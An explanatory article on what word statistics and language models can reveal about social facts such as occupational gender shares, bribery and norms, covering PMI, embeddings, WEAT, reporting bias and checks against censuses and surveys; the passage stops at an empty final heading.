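# Which social facts about a community can be learned from the statistics of its language

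## How facts about a community get into word statistics

People who write newspapers, forum posts, novels and web pages record, mostly without intending to, who does which job, whom people trust and what they disapprove of. Social scientists and computer scientists try to recover this information from large bodies of text by counting which words appear near which others, or by training statistical models on the text and examining what the models have learned. They are looking for *social facts*, which are facts about a community other than facts about its language, such as its level of trust or the share of its nurses who are women.

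Two communities might share a language and differ only in how often their officials take bribes. Some of that difference will appear in their texts explicitly. Where bribery is common, newspapers have more trials to report, and people complain online about what a building permit really cost them. Some of it will appear through what writers take for granted. A guide to registering a car may advise bringing cash in an envelope without using the word "bribe", because every local reader knows what the envelope is for. How the difference appears also depends on who writes and in what style. If officials punish critics, the complaints come from anonymous accounts and emigrants, while the local press keeps to formal, respectful prose.

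These routes into text can work against one another. A community that prosecutes every case of bribery may print the word "bribe" more often than one where bribery is so ordinary, or so dangerous to mention, that nobody writes about it. Researchers call this gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them *reporting bias*. Because word statistics measure the texts, only evidence from outside the texts can show whether they also reflect the community.

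### Counting the company a word keeps

The methods all rest on the *distributional hypothesis*, an idea from 1950s linguistics that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, trace it to the linguists Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, who noticed that synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear near the same words. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, illustrate it with a made-up word. Someone who hears that Joe boiled water in the "balak" for his morning tea will guess that a balak is something like a kettle, since "boiled", "water" and "tea" also appear near "kettle". Turney and Pantel (2010), in *From Frequency to Meaning*, base it on a broader claim, which they call the statistical semantics hypothesis, that patterns in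 how people use words are a guide to what people mean.

Both are claims about meaning, and inferring social facts from meaning takes a further step. A dictionary would define "official" identically for the two communities, but the words that appear near it differ because the writers have had different dealings with officials. Statistics of context do not separate a word's meaning from its users' experiences, and Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, argue that no purely statistical method could. In their view, a learner that picks up meaning from use also picks up the community's history and prejudices, because all of these are regularities in the same data.

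The simplest statistic is a count of co-occurrences. A researcher picks a window, say four words to either side of a target word, and counts how often each other word falls inside it. Raw counts are a poor guide, because common words fall near everything. The usual correction is *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), a measure that goes back to Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*. It compares how often two words meet with how often they would meet if each were scattered through the text at random:

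PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and p(x, y) the share that contain both words.

Suppose the first community's text has 1,000,000 windows, with "official" in 1,000 of them and "bribe" in 500. If the two words occurred independently, we would expect them to share 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.0005 = 0.5 windows. If they share 50, they occur together 100 times as often as expected by chance, and their PMI is log₂(100) ≈ 6.6. In the second community, the totals are the same but the words share only 5 windows. That is ten times as often as expected by chance, so their PMI is 3.3. Each unit of PMI is a doubling, so the difference of 3.3 between the communities corresponds to a tenfold difference in shared windows.

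A PMI of zero means that two words occur together exactly as often as expected by chance. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) gives "costa" and "rica" as a pair with a very high PMI, and "politics" and "cereal" as a pair whose PMI is probably below zero. Two properties of PMI cause problems for social measurement. First, most pairs of words never occur together in a finite text, so their PMI is minus infinity. A common fix is to replace every negative value with zero. Second, rare words get inflated scores. A misspelling that occurs once in the million windows, next to "official", has a PMI of about 10, well above that of "bribe". An appendix to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, describes a partial fix, which raises the counts of context words to the power 0.75 so that rare words are treated as slightly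 less rare.

Small counts also make the comparison less reliable. The second community's 5 shared windows could easily have been 3 or 8 in another sample of its writing, which would put PMI anywhere from 2.6 to 4.0. That much variation wouldn't change the ordering when the counts are 50 and 5, but it might well when they are 8 and 5, and counts from small towns and small languages are often that small.

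### From counts to vectors

A single pair of words is weak evidence about a community, so the next step is to use all of a word's neighbours. Each word gets a row in a large table, with one column for every other word in the vocabulary, and each cell holds the number of times the two words occur near each other. The row is a *vector*, a list of numbers that fixes a point in space. Jurafsky and Martin give three columns from such a table for Wikipedia. Near "cherry", "pie" occurs 442 times, "data" 8 times and "computer" twice. For "digital" the counts are 5, 1,683 and 1,670, and for "information" they are 5, 3,982 and 3,325.

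To compare two rows, researchers take the cosine of the angle between them. They multiply the matching entries, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The division keeps a word from looking similar to everything just because it is common. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The cosine between "information" and "digital", computed from the three columns above, is 0.996, while the cosine between "information" and "cherry" is 0.018.

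With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a full table has 2.5 billion cells, nearly all of them empty. A *word embedding* replaces each row with a much shorter list, typically of about 300 numbers, which the computer learns from the words that occur nearby. The best-known program, word2vec, does this without building the table. It gives every word a random vector and then goes through the text. When "apricot" occurs near "jam", the program moves their vectors closer together. It also picks a few words at random, such as "aardvark", and moves their vectors away from that of "apricot".

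This procedure gives nearly the same result as counting. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved in 2014 that word2vec implicitly factors the table of PMI values, a result that *Word Embeddings as Statistical Estimators* (2023) restates. At word2vec's optimum, the dot product of a word's vector and a context word's vector equals the PMI of the pair, minus a constant that depends on how many random words the program draws. With only 300 numbers per word the match cannot be exact, but *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015) reports that it is close, which means that the enormous table has a fairly simple underlying structure.

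Compression makes each word's vector depend on all the words that appear near it, which can correct errors in the direct counts. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) that the phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers mention a nurse's sex when it is unexpected. From those counts alone, one would conclude that most nurses are men. In the embedding, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male", because many other words appear near both "nurse" and words for women.

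*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that in word embeddings computed from Wikipedia, the months of the year lie on a circle in calendar order. They do so because how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on the time between them. The researchers then removed every entry for a pair of months from a co-occurrence table of 25,000 words and recomputed the embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because their co-occurrence with other words also reflects the season. For example, "ski" tends to occur with December, and "beach" and "hurricane" with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but number words used in their place were not.

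Their mathematical explanation also applies to social facts. Suppose a hidden variable, such as the time of year, makes many words more likely at some of its values than at others. Its signal in the table grows with the number of words it affects, while deleting the 144 cells for pairs of months changes the table by a fixed amount, so the signal can survive if the variable affects enough words. By the same reasoning, bribery could still be detectable in a community's text after a censor had removed every sentence that pairs "official" with "bribe", but only if it also changed the use of many other words, such as "permit", "envelope" and "cousin". The seasons clearly affect the use of many words, but that is not a safe assumption for most social facts.

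### Axes and association tests

Embeddings let researchers study a community by measuring distances between the words it uses. In the embeddings Bailey and colleagues used, "scientist" has a cosine similarity of 0.767 with "researcher", 0.204 with "smart" and 0.036 with "instead". These numbers have no natural unit, so researchers nearly always compare them with each other.

One way to do so is to place words on an axis between two opposed words. Bolukbasi and colleagues took a word embedding trained on Google News and subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she", which gives a direction running from "he" to "she". Projecting a word onto this axis measures how far along it the word lies. If all vectors have length 1, this position is proportional to the word's cosine with "she" minus its cosine with "he". For a word with a cosine of 0.40 with "she" and 0.25 with "he", the difference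 is 0.15, so the word falls on the female side. Among occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female extreme, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the male extreme.

Any pair of opposites defines an axis. To compare the two communities, a researcher might train a separate embedding on each one's texts, draw a line from "honest" to "corrupt" in both, and see where "official" falls. Each training run orients its space arbitrarily, so raw coordinates are not comparable between the embeddings. Orientation does not affect the cosines within each space, so the researcher can still compare the two projections.

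An axis between two single words is affected by every use of those words, including irrelevant ones. "Honest", for example, also occurs in "to be honest", which has little to do with officials. The *Word Embedding Association Test* (WEAT), which Caliskan-Islam and colleagues introduced, therefore uses sets of words. They modelled it on a psychological experiment, the *Implicit Association Test* (IAT), which infers a person's associations from how fast they sort words or pictures. Most people sort faster when flowers share a response with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are swapped. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

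The test needs two sets of target words of equal size, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w first receives a score, its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with those in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

The effect size is then the difference between the average scores of the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words together:

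d = [ mean s(x, A, B) − mean s(y, A, B) ] / standard deviation of s over X and Y

Take "nurse" and "librarian" as X, "engineer" and "mechanic" as Y, a set of female words ("she", "woman", "sister") as A and their male counterparts as B, with invented cosines:

| Target word | Mean cosine with female words | Mean cosine with male words | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| librarian | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
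| engineer | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| mechanic | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.15 |

The average score is 0.10 for X and −0.10 for Y, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.112, so d = 0.20 / 0.112 = 1.79, close to the maximum of 2. To check whether chance could explain this difference, the test splits the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large. Four words allow only six splits, so even this clean separation would occur by chance one time in six. The smallest sets that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took from psychology have eight words each, and their lists of flowers and insects have twenty-five each.

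A WEAT effect size of 1.79 is not comparable to an effect size in psychology, where 0.8 already counts as large. As Caliskan-Islam and colleagues stress, the "subjects" of a WEAT are words. The denominator measures variation among those words, and nothing in the calculation reflects how much the people who wrote the text differ from one another. The score may also be too high. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, found that the score can depend on how frequent the chosen words are.

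### Learning the same regularities by prediction

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn from text differently, by predicting the next word. Given the words so far, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, compare the training to a guessing game. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and after each wrong guess the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more probable. Over trillions of words, the model learns that dahlias are flowers and that the square root of 4 is 2, because such knowledge helps with prediction.

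Social regularities also help predict the next word. If "The professor said that" is followed by "he" often enough in the training text, a good predictor will give "he" a higher probability, even if no sentence states that most professors are men. Similarly, if two models were each trained on the writing of one of the imagined communities, one might rate "bribe" as more likely than "form" after "To speed up the permit, he handed the official a", while the other might rate "form" as more likely.

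A language model can use thousands of preceding words, so it can learn patterns that no table of word pairs contains, such as that a payment at a customs post is routine in one country and scandalous in another. Word pairs still matter, because language models learn pairwise statistics before more complicated ones, according to earlier findings cited by Karkada and colleagues, who also found the circle of months in both large language models and simple embeddings.

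Developers call this first stage of training *pretraining* and the resulting model a *base model*. *Post-training* then shapes how the model answers. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into training on following instructions, on preferences between pairs of answers, and on problems with checkable solutions. In their example of preference training, someone asks how to embezzle money. One answer is a refusal and the other begins with fake expense reports, and training makes the refusal more probable.

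A social fact can therefore be related to a model in several ways. It is *recoverable* if some method can estimate it from text better than chance or a simple baseline, as when PMI ranks the two communities correctly. It is *absorbed* if it shapes a trained model's behaviour, whether or not anyone tries to extract it. For example, a model that has absorbed the prevalence of bribery will generate stories in which people bribe officials for permits. The values a model *expresses* can differ from the facts it has absorbed, so the same model's output may condemn bribery when a user asks whether paying an official is acceptable. A model's *default values* are those in its answers when nobody has asked it to speak for a particular group, and they need not match the conduct or opinions of the people whose text it learned from.

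Recovering a fact from a model's internal vectors does not prove that the model has absorbed it. Researchers often recover such facts with a *linear probe*, a simple formula that reads some quantity off the vectors. Karkada and colleagues prove that linear probes can easily read off spatial and temporal coordinates whenever co-occurrence depends smoothly on distance. Their result concerns what the vectors contain. Showing that the model uses this information requires further experiments, which exist for a few cases, including arithmetic with months and days.

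### What to check the estimates against

An estimate from text needs an *external measure*, which is a survey, census, experiment or index compiled without using that text. Which measure is suitable depends on the kind of fact.

Material and demographic facts, such as who holds which job, are the easiest to check, because governments count them. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used 2015 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for the share of women in each occupation, and the 1990 census for the share of women among people called Kelly or Jamie. These figures match the words only roughly. The embedding had no vectors for phrases, so they had to shorten "chemical engineer" to "engineer".

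Shared beliefs about groups are harder to establish, since a belief can be widespread and false. Psychologists measure them with direct questions or with the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Researchers can average IAT scores over the residents of a place, as van Loon and colleagues did for American metropolitan areas. From text alone, researchers often cannot tell a belief from a demographic fact. One would expect an embedding to place "nurse" near "woman" if most nurses are women, but also if people merely think so.

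The standard source on norms and values is the World Values Survey, which repeatedly puts the same questions to samples of people in many countries. Respondents say whether most people can be trusted, which is the usual measure of *generalized trust*, meaning trust in people in general, including strangers. They also rate how justifiable it is to accept a bribe. This rating measures an *injunctive norm*, what people think ought to be done, and not the *descriptive norm*, what most people do, which can be very different for bribery.

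How institutions work is the hardest kind of fact to check. Bribes, for example, can't be fully counted because both parties have reason to hide them. The most common substitute is the Corruption Perceptions Index, in which Transparency International scores each country's public sector every year from 0 (most corrupt) to 100 (cleanest). The scores draw on the judgements of experts and business people, so they measure how corrupt a country seems to them. Surveys that ask residents whether they have paid a bribe measure bribery more directly, at least for small payments. The people who judge a country have usually read about it, and some of what they read may be the same news that went into the word counts. If the index and the text agree, the reason could therefore be the country's reputation as much as the behaviour of its officials.

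## What theory says text can and cannot reveal

An external measure can show that an estimate from text is wrong, but explaining the error requires a theory of what people choose to write about. The best-developed part of that theory concerns reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme measured it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), using Google's counts of short phrases from about a trillion words of web text. In those counts, "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times, and "was late" is fifteen times as frequent as "was on time".

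Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits. Speakers follow what the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity, giving as much information as the listener needs and leaving out what the listener can infer. They also prefer subjects that interest people. Speakers may therefore mention that a man has one leg, but they usually don't mention that a man has two. Similarly, a report on a forest fire lists the homes it destroyed but does not mention the chipmunks.

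Their transport figures give a rough idea of the effect's size. In 2006 the United States had about 4.3 million car crashes and 83 plane crashes. The web text contains 1.7 million mentions of car crashes and 600,000 of plane crashes, or 0.4 mentions per car crash and about 7,300 per plane crash. These ratios differ by a factor of 18,000, though they are crude because the text covers more than one country and one year.

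The number of mentions is therefore a product of two quantities:

mentions = rate of the event × chance that someone writes about it

The rate at which a community's texts mention something is how often it happens multiplied by the share of cases people write about. Suppose officials in one community take 20 bribes per 1,000 dealings with the public, and people write about 1 bribe in 100. That gives 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 mentions per 1,000 dealings. In another community, officials take 1 bribe per 1,000 dealings and people write about 1 in 5, which also gives 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. Bribery is twenty times as common in the first community, but the rate of mentions is the same. Collecting more text would make both estimates of that rate more precise, but it would not show which community has more bribery.

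If a bribe were equally likely to be reported in both communities, the ratio of mentions would equal the ratio of bribes. This is unlikely, because people have less reason to mention a bribe where bribery is ordinary, so the chance of a report tends to fall as the rate of bribery rises. In the example, it falls exactly in proportion, so the counts carry no information about the rate. If it fell any faster, the more corrupt community would appear less corrupt. Comparisons over time have the same weakness, because mentions of bribery may rise while bribery declines when a government stops jailing journalists.

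### Evidence that could separate the two communities

Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for sentences in which writers show what they expect. "I forgot the money to buy groceries" presupposes that people pay for groceries, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Even if there are only 20 bribes per 1,000 dealings, people who need a building permit will expect to pay a bribe if most of them happen at the building office. They might write that the clerk stamped the plans "and didn't even ask for anything", or that they had to go home for the envelope. They may well have a euphemism, such as "tea money", and advise newcomers how much to bring. Where bribes are rare, the few accounts should read like news, with a name, a sum, an arrest and outrage.

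A researcher could therefore count how often writers are surprised by a bribe and how often they are surprised by its absence. These counts would supply a second equation for the two unknowns, but an imperfect one, because they reflect what people expect, and expectations can outlast the practice or rest on rumour. Sentences expressing such surprise are also scarce. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) reports that a 2011 attempt to collect everyday rules from disappointed expectations found too few of them to be of much use.

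### Whether language models correct for the bias

A language model combines evidence from many contexts, so it might infer that people breathe even if it rarely reads that they do. Shwartz and Choi tested this on three older models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They took the real frequency of actions such as eating, blinking and dying from American statistics and compared it with Google's phrase counts and with the models' predictions after openings such as "The person is". They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The phrase counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77, so all three models were further from reality than the raw counts. The models did better than the counts on some common actions, such as blinking, but exaggerated rare ones. BERT overestimated dying, perhaps because it had learned from Wikipedia, which contains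 many biographies of dead people.

Another experiment gave models sentences about disappointed expectations, such as "But surprisingly she did not lose her appetite," to help them choose the likelier of two outcomes of an everyday event. Adding these sentences lowered accuracy in four of five models, often because the models gave too little weight to the word "not".

Later tests of colour gave a better result. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) asked people directly for the typical colours of objects, because an answer key taken from Wikipedia would have had the same bias as the models. Smaller models had amplified the bias in text, but Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that the much larger PaLM and GPT-3 largely overcame it.

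Colour may be an unusually easy case. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a study of models that learn from captioned images, points out that the black of a pair of shoes looks much like the black of a horse, so a model can combine what it has learned about each word. "Before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike. Captions also seldom mention such relations in time. About 0.2% of captions in a large web collection do, while 3.2% contain the word "black". The study concludes that adding more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem.

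*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports a limit that matters more for social facts. Models separate impossible events from possible ones well, since almost nobody writes about the impossible, but they are worse at separating unlikely events from likely ones, because unlikely events make good stories. Bribery is possible everywhere, but communities differ in how likely it is. None of these tests asked a model how common something like bribery is in a community, so success on questions about things like bananas is weak evidence that a model could answer.

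### Norms that nobody needs to state

The same formula applies to norms if the event is a breach. When nearly everyone follows a norm, breaches are rare and likely to make the news, while compliance goes unmentioned. Newspapers report on parents who abandon their children rather than parents who collect them from school. Anyone who assumed that behavior is as common in life as it is in the news would be badly wrong about the descriptive norm, but the words in the reports, such as "heartless" and "arrested", would still be a good guide to the injunctive norm.

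A norm that nobody breaks or questions may hardly appear in text. People spell it out mainly for children and foreigners, or reveal it in a complaint that a guest "didn't even take off his shoes". People write far more about disputed norms, because each side has to argue its case. English speakers, for example, debate at length how much to tip but write very little about whether to pay for the meal. The volume of discussion is therefore a poor measure of how firmly a community holds a norm, and the two may even be inversely related.

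### Maps recovered from text

Geography offers the clearest evidence that writers record facts without meaning to. *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) compared 50 large American cities using samples of three to five million words from each of three newspapers. It used latent semantic analysis, an older relative of word embeddings, to calculate how similar the contexts of each pair of city names were. Multidimensional scaling then placed cities with similar contexts close together on a plane. The resulting maps' correlations with the real map ranged from 0.28 for the *New York Times* to 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*.

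The number of times a newspaper mentioned a city also correlated with the city's population, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.85. When 28 students in Memphis did the same tasks, they placed the cities more accurately than the newspapers' word statistics did, but their population estimates were worse, with a correlation of 0.51. Some of the newspapers' errors look like reporting bias. Atlanta, with 394,000 inhabitants, got more mentions in the *New York Times* sample than Chicago, with 2.8 million, probably because Atlanta hosted the Olympics during the sample period.

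These maps lacked an orientation, because similarities between cities fix only the distances between them, and flipping a map from north to south leaves those distances unchanged. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) also stresses this limitation. Orienting the map requires outside information, such as an atlas. Text might likewise show that writers describe the officials of certain countries in similar terms, without showing which group of countries is corrupt.

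The method also works on fictional places. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) reports that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. Researchers therefore recover the world as writers describe it. Those descriptions match the real locations of American cities, but what people write about the honesty of officials could reflect the officials' reputation rather than their conduct.

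Large language models allow much better maps. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to read coordinates off the internal vectors of Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. For places not used in training the probes, they explained 88% to 91% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that models learn a coherent picture of the world rather than just superficial statistics. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) had found only limited geographic information in earlier models, with more in the larger ones.

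Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis on the same 39,585 places using simple word embeddings, which explained 50% to 59% of the variation. The embeddings can pick up quite incidental associations. For example, places further east lie closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and places further south lie closer to "dengue".

Most of Llama-2's advantage came from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average coordinates of each place's country would explain 96% of the variation. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe, a word embedding. When Barenholtz withheld a whole continent from training, every probe did worse than guessing the same average coordinates for every place. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*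 (2026) likewise obtained only approximate positions from newer models.

The mathematics that Karkada and colleagues used to explain the circle of months also predicts that coarse position is easier to recover than fine position. If how often two places occur together depends on the distance between them, the strongest patterns in the embedding change slowly across the map, and weaker ones add detail. It is less clear how much position can be recovered when the place names don't occur together in the text. The circle of months still appeared without direct co-occurrence of month names, but *Reconstructing Maps from Text* reports that traditional models need direct co-occurrence of city names to rebuild a map.

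### Relations that nobody writes down

One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is, as "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Writers mention places all the time, but they almost never state entailments. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) examines whether text nonetheless contains enough information to recover them.

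Their proof starts with an imaginary speaker who picks at random among the sentences she believes. After saying x, she is exactly as likely to say y as to repeat x if x entails y, and less likely otherwise. Real people choose what to say, so the proof then turns to speakers who follow Grice: they try to inform the listener and to keep it short. Such a speaker has little reason to add "I have a cat" after "I have two cats". For these speakers, x entails y exactly when

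p(x, then y) / p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then stop)

The left side compares saying y after x with stopping after x. The right side makes the same comparison for a speaker who has just said y. If the two sides are equal, y is as redundant after x as it is after itself.

The result assumes that speakers say only what they believe and avoid all redundancy, and that listeners take in everything. It also assumes that the probabilities are known exactly. Merrill and colleagues estimate that getting them from counts would take about 10 billion four-word sentences, roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3. For ten-word sentences, it would take ten million times as much.

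A more general theorem in the same paper doesn't depend on a particular theory of speakers. It proves that a relation between meanings is recoverable in principle as long as any difference in that relation changes the probability of at least one text, although the proof gives no method for finding the relation. By the same reasoning, enough writing would distinguish the two communities if, and only if, the higher rate of bribery makes at least one text more or less probable.

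*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the entailment formula on real language models, using sentence pairs that people had labelled. On general collections of such pairs, the formula detected entailment better than chance and worked better with more accurate models. However, entailed sentences were more likely to come next, the opposite of what was predicted. People repeat themselves for emphasis, sum up and draw conclusions. A restaurant critic, for example, lists everything wrong with the oysters and then adds that they were disappointing. In six collections of text, between 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences were entailed by the five before them, while speakers who avoided all redundancy would produce at most about one such sentence in 100,000.

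So the signal was there, but a researcher who trusted the theory and had no labelled pairs would have drawn the opposite conclusion from it. An estimate of bribery that rests on assumptions about who reports what could be wrong in the same way, and researchers could detect the error only with an external measure.

### The argument that form is not enough

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training on text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning" (quoted in Merrill and colleagues). They define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends. In their thought experiment, a clever octopus taps the cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate their messages. Then one of the people meets a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus cannot give useful advice, because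 it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks.

Christopher Potts and Julian Michael replied that speakers' intentions leave traces in the form of what they say. People try to be truthful and informative, so the sentences they put together depend on what those sentences mean. The entailment proof makes this reply precise but answers only part of the objection, because it recovers relations between sentences, and someone who knew all of these relations would still not know which sentences are true. Similarly, the maps showed where the cities lay relative to one another but not which way was north.

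In most work on social facts, the researcher closes that gap. Someone who measures whether "nurse" is closer to "she" or "he" already understands all three words and can look up nurses in a census. The result doesn't depend on whether the embedding understands anything. The objection matters more when no evidence outside the text is available, for example on whether complaints about officials are true or how many bribes occur for each complaint.

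It also matters for skills that people learn by watching and doing, such as how to offer an official money without giving offence. Gordon and Van Durme suspect that some basic knowledge never gets into text because people acquire it through physical experience. The same limit applies to people who depend on language to learn about a subject. *Event knowledge in large language models* cites evidence that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals reflect the incomplete information in what sighted people say.

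### Which facts should be easy and which hard

Facts that grammar makes people record should be the easiest to recover. An English writer who refers back to a nurse will usually write "he" or "she", even when the nurse's sex is irrelevant, so writers should report a person's sex often and at fairly similar rates across occupations. Word statistics should therefore closely track the share of women in each occupation. If grammar is the reason, they should track it less closely in Finnish, whose pronouns do not distinguish men from women.

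Facts that affect the use of many words, such as a country's region or wealth, should also be possible to infer from text, at least coarsely. Trust and corruption tend to correlate with both, so a method could rank countries well just by identifying which ones are rich or Scandinavian. The accuracy of such a method should drop sharply among neighbours with similar incomes, and drop again if researchers withhold a whole region from training, as happened when predicting coordinates.

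Where a community's reputation differs from its conduct, estimates from text should follow reputation. For example, a country that has reduced bribery in its customs service should still look corrupt for some years, both in newly trained embeddings and in indices based on expert opinion. Surveys of whether people have paid a bribe should show the change sooner.

Conduct that people hide or take for granted should be the hardest to learn about from text. Counts of the word "bribe" should depend at least as much on press freedom as on bribery, and measures of surprise should be more informative than counts. Text should reveal what people condemn better than how many people comply with a norm, and it should reveal least about the rules that everyone already follows.

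## Beliefs about groups, checked against surveys and censuses

The share of women in each occupation should be one of the easiest facts to recover from English text, because writers indicate a person's sex whenever they use "he" or "she". Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested this in a 2017 *Science* paper, using embeddings trained on 840 billion words from the web. They used a variant of WEAT that scores each word separately to measure how much closer each of 50 occupations lay to female words than to male words. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with official figures for the percentage of women in each occupation, so they explained about 81% of the variation.

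The researchers also tested 50 first names that Americans give to both girls and boys, such as Casey and Jordan. The strength of each name's association with women in the embedding had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of women among people with that name, although the census figures were from 1990 and the text was much newer. An embedding has only one vector for each word, so the vector for "Will" mixes the name with the verb. To reduce this problem, the researchers dropped the 20% of names whose vectors were least similar to those of other names.

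*Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) found a weaker relationship in an embedding trained on Google News. The embedding's gender associations explained 50% of the variation in women's share of occupations, or 60% among professional jobs such as nurse, engineer and judge. The two teams used different lists of occupations and measures of distance, and either could have contributed to the difference. The choice of text is probably not the main reason, because Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also scored their occupations with a Google News embedding, and those scores had a correlation of 0.88 with their original ones.

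Ethnicity was harder to recover than gender. Garg and colleagues used common surnames to represent each group and compared the results with 2010 census data. The associations explained 28% of the variation in the Hispanic share of occupations but only 6.5% for the Asian share. They could not study Black Americans this way because Black and white Americans share too many surnames. English grammar doesn't make writers mention anyone's ethnicity, so we would expect weaker results for ethnicity if the gender results depend heavily on pronouns. But the results could also be weaker because surnames identify a group less reliably than "she" and "he" do, and because Asian Americans are a small share of the workers in most occupations, which leaves less variation to explain.

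### Occupations over the twentieth century

Garg and colleagues also used separate embeddings for each decade from 1910 to 1990. An occupation's score was related to its share of women in every decade, but less strongly than in Google News, explaining as little as 12% of the variation. A single line fitted to all the decades explained 24%, and adding a separate term for each decade raised this only to 30%, so a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in 1920 as in 1980.

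From the 1950s to the 1990s, occupation names moved closer, on average, to words for women as women's share of these jobs rose. Two series that both rise over so few decades will agree closely whether or not one reflects the other, so this is weaker evidence than the consistency of the line.

The scores were better at ranking occupations than at estimating the share of women in each. In the historical texts, occupations with equal numbers of women and men were still closer to words for men. A researcher who took a score of zero to mean an even split would therefore have underestimated women's share in every decade. The Google News scores had almost no such offset.

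### Associations measured in people

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also checked their embeddings against beliefs. They took word lists from published experiments with the IAT, which measures how quickly people pair words, and ran the same comparisons as WEATs:

| Association | Effect size in people (IAT) | Effect size in the embedding (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
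| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Men and career, women and family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Men and mathematics, women and the arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Men and science, women and the arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

In all six cases, the embedding had the same association as people did. The two columns are on different scales, but their rankings can still be compared, and the rankings are not similar. The link between women and family was the weakest of the six in people and the strongest in the embedding. Psychologists had already found all six associations before anyone looked for them in text. To show that embeddings track beliefs, researchers also need cases in which people have little or no association.

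Another comparison used names from an experiment in which economists sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers. With the same résumé, applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview than those with African American names. In the embedding, the European American names were closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.28 or 1.50 depending on the list of pleasant words. This result agrees with the experiment only if pleasantness is a fair proxy for an employer's decision, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues assumed.

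Gender associations, at least, appear in many kinds of text. Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, found gender stereotypes in all seven collections they examined. The collections total more than 65 million words and include telephone calls, television scripts, old children's books and the speech of children whose average age was just under three.

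### Ratings of everyday things

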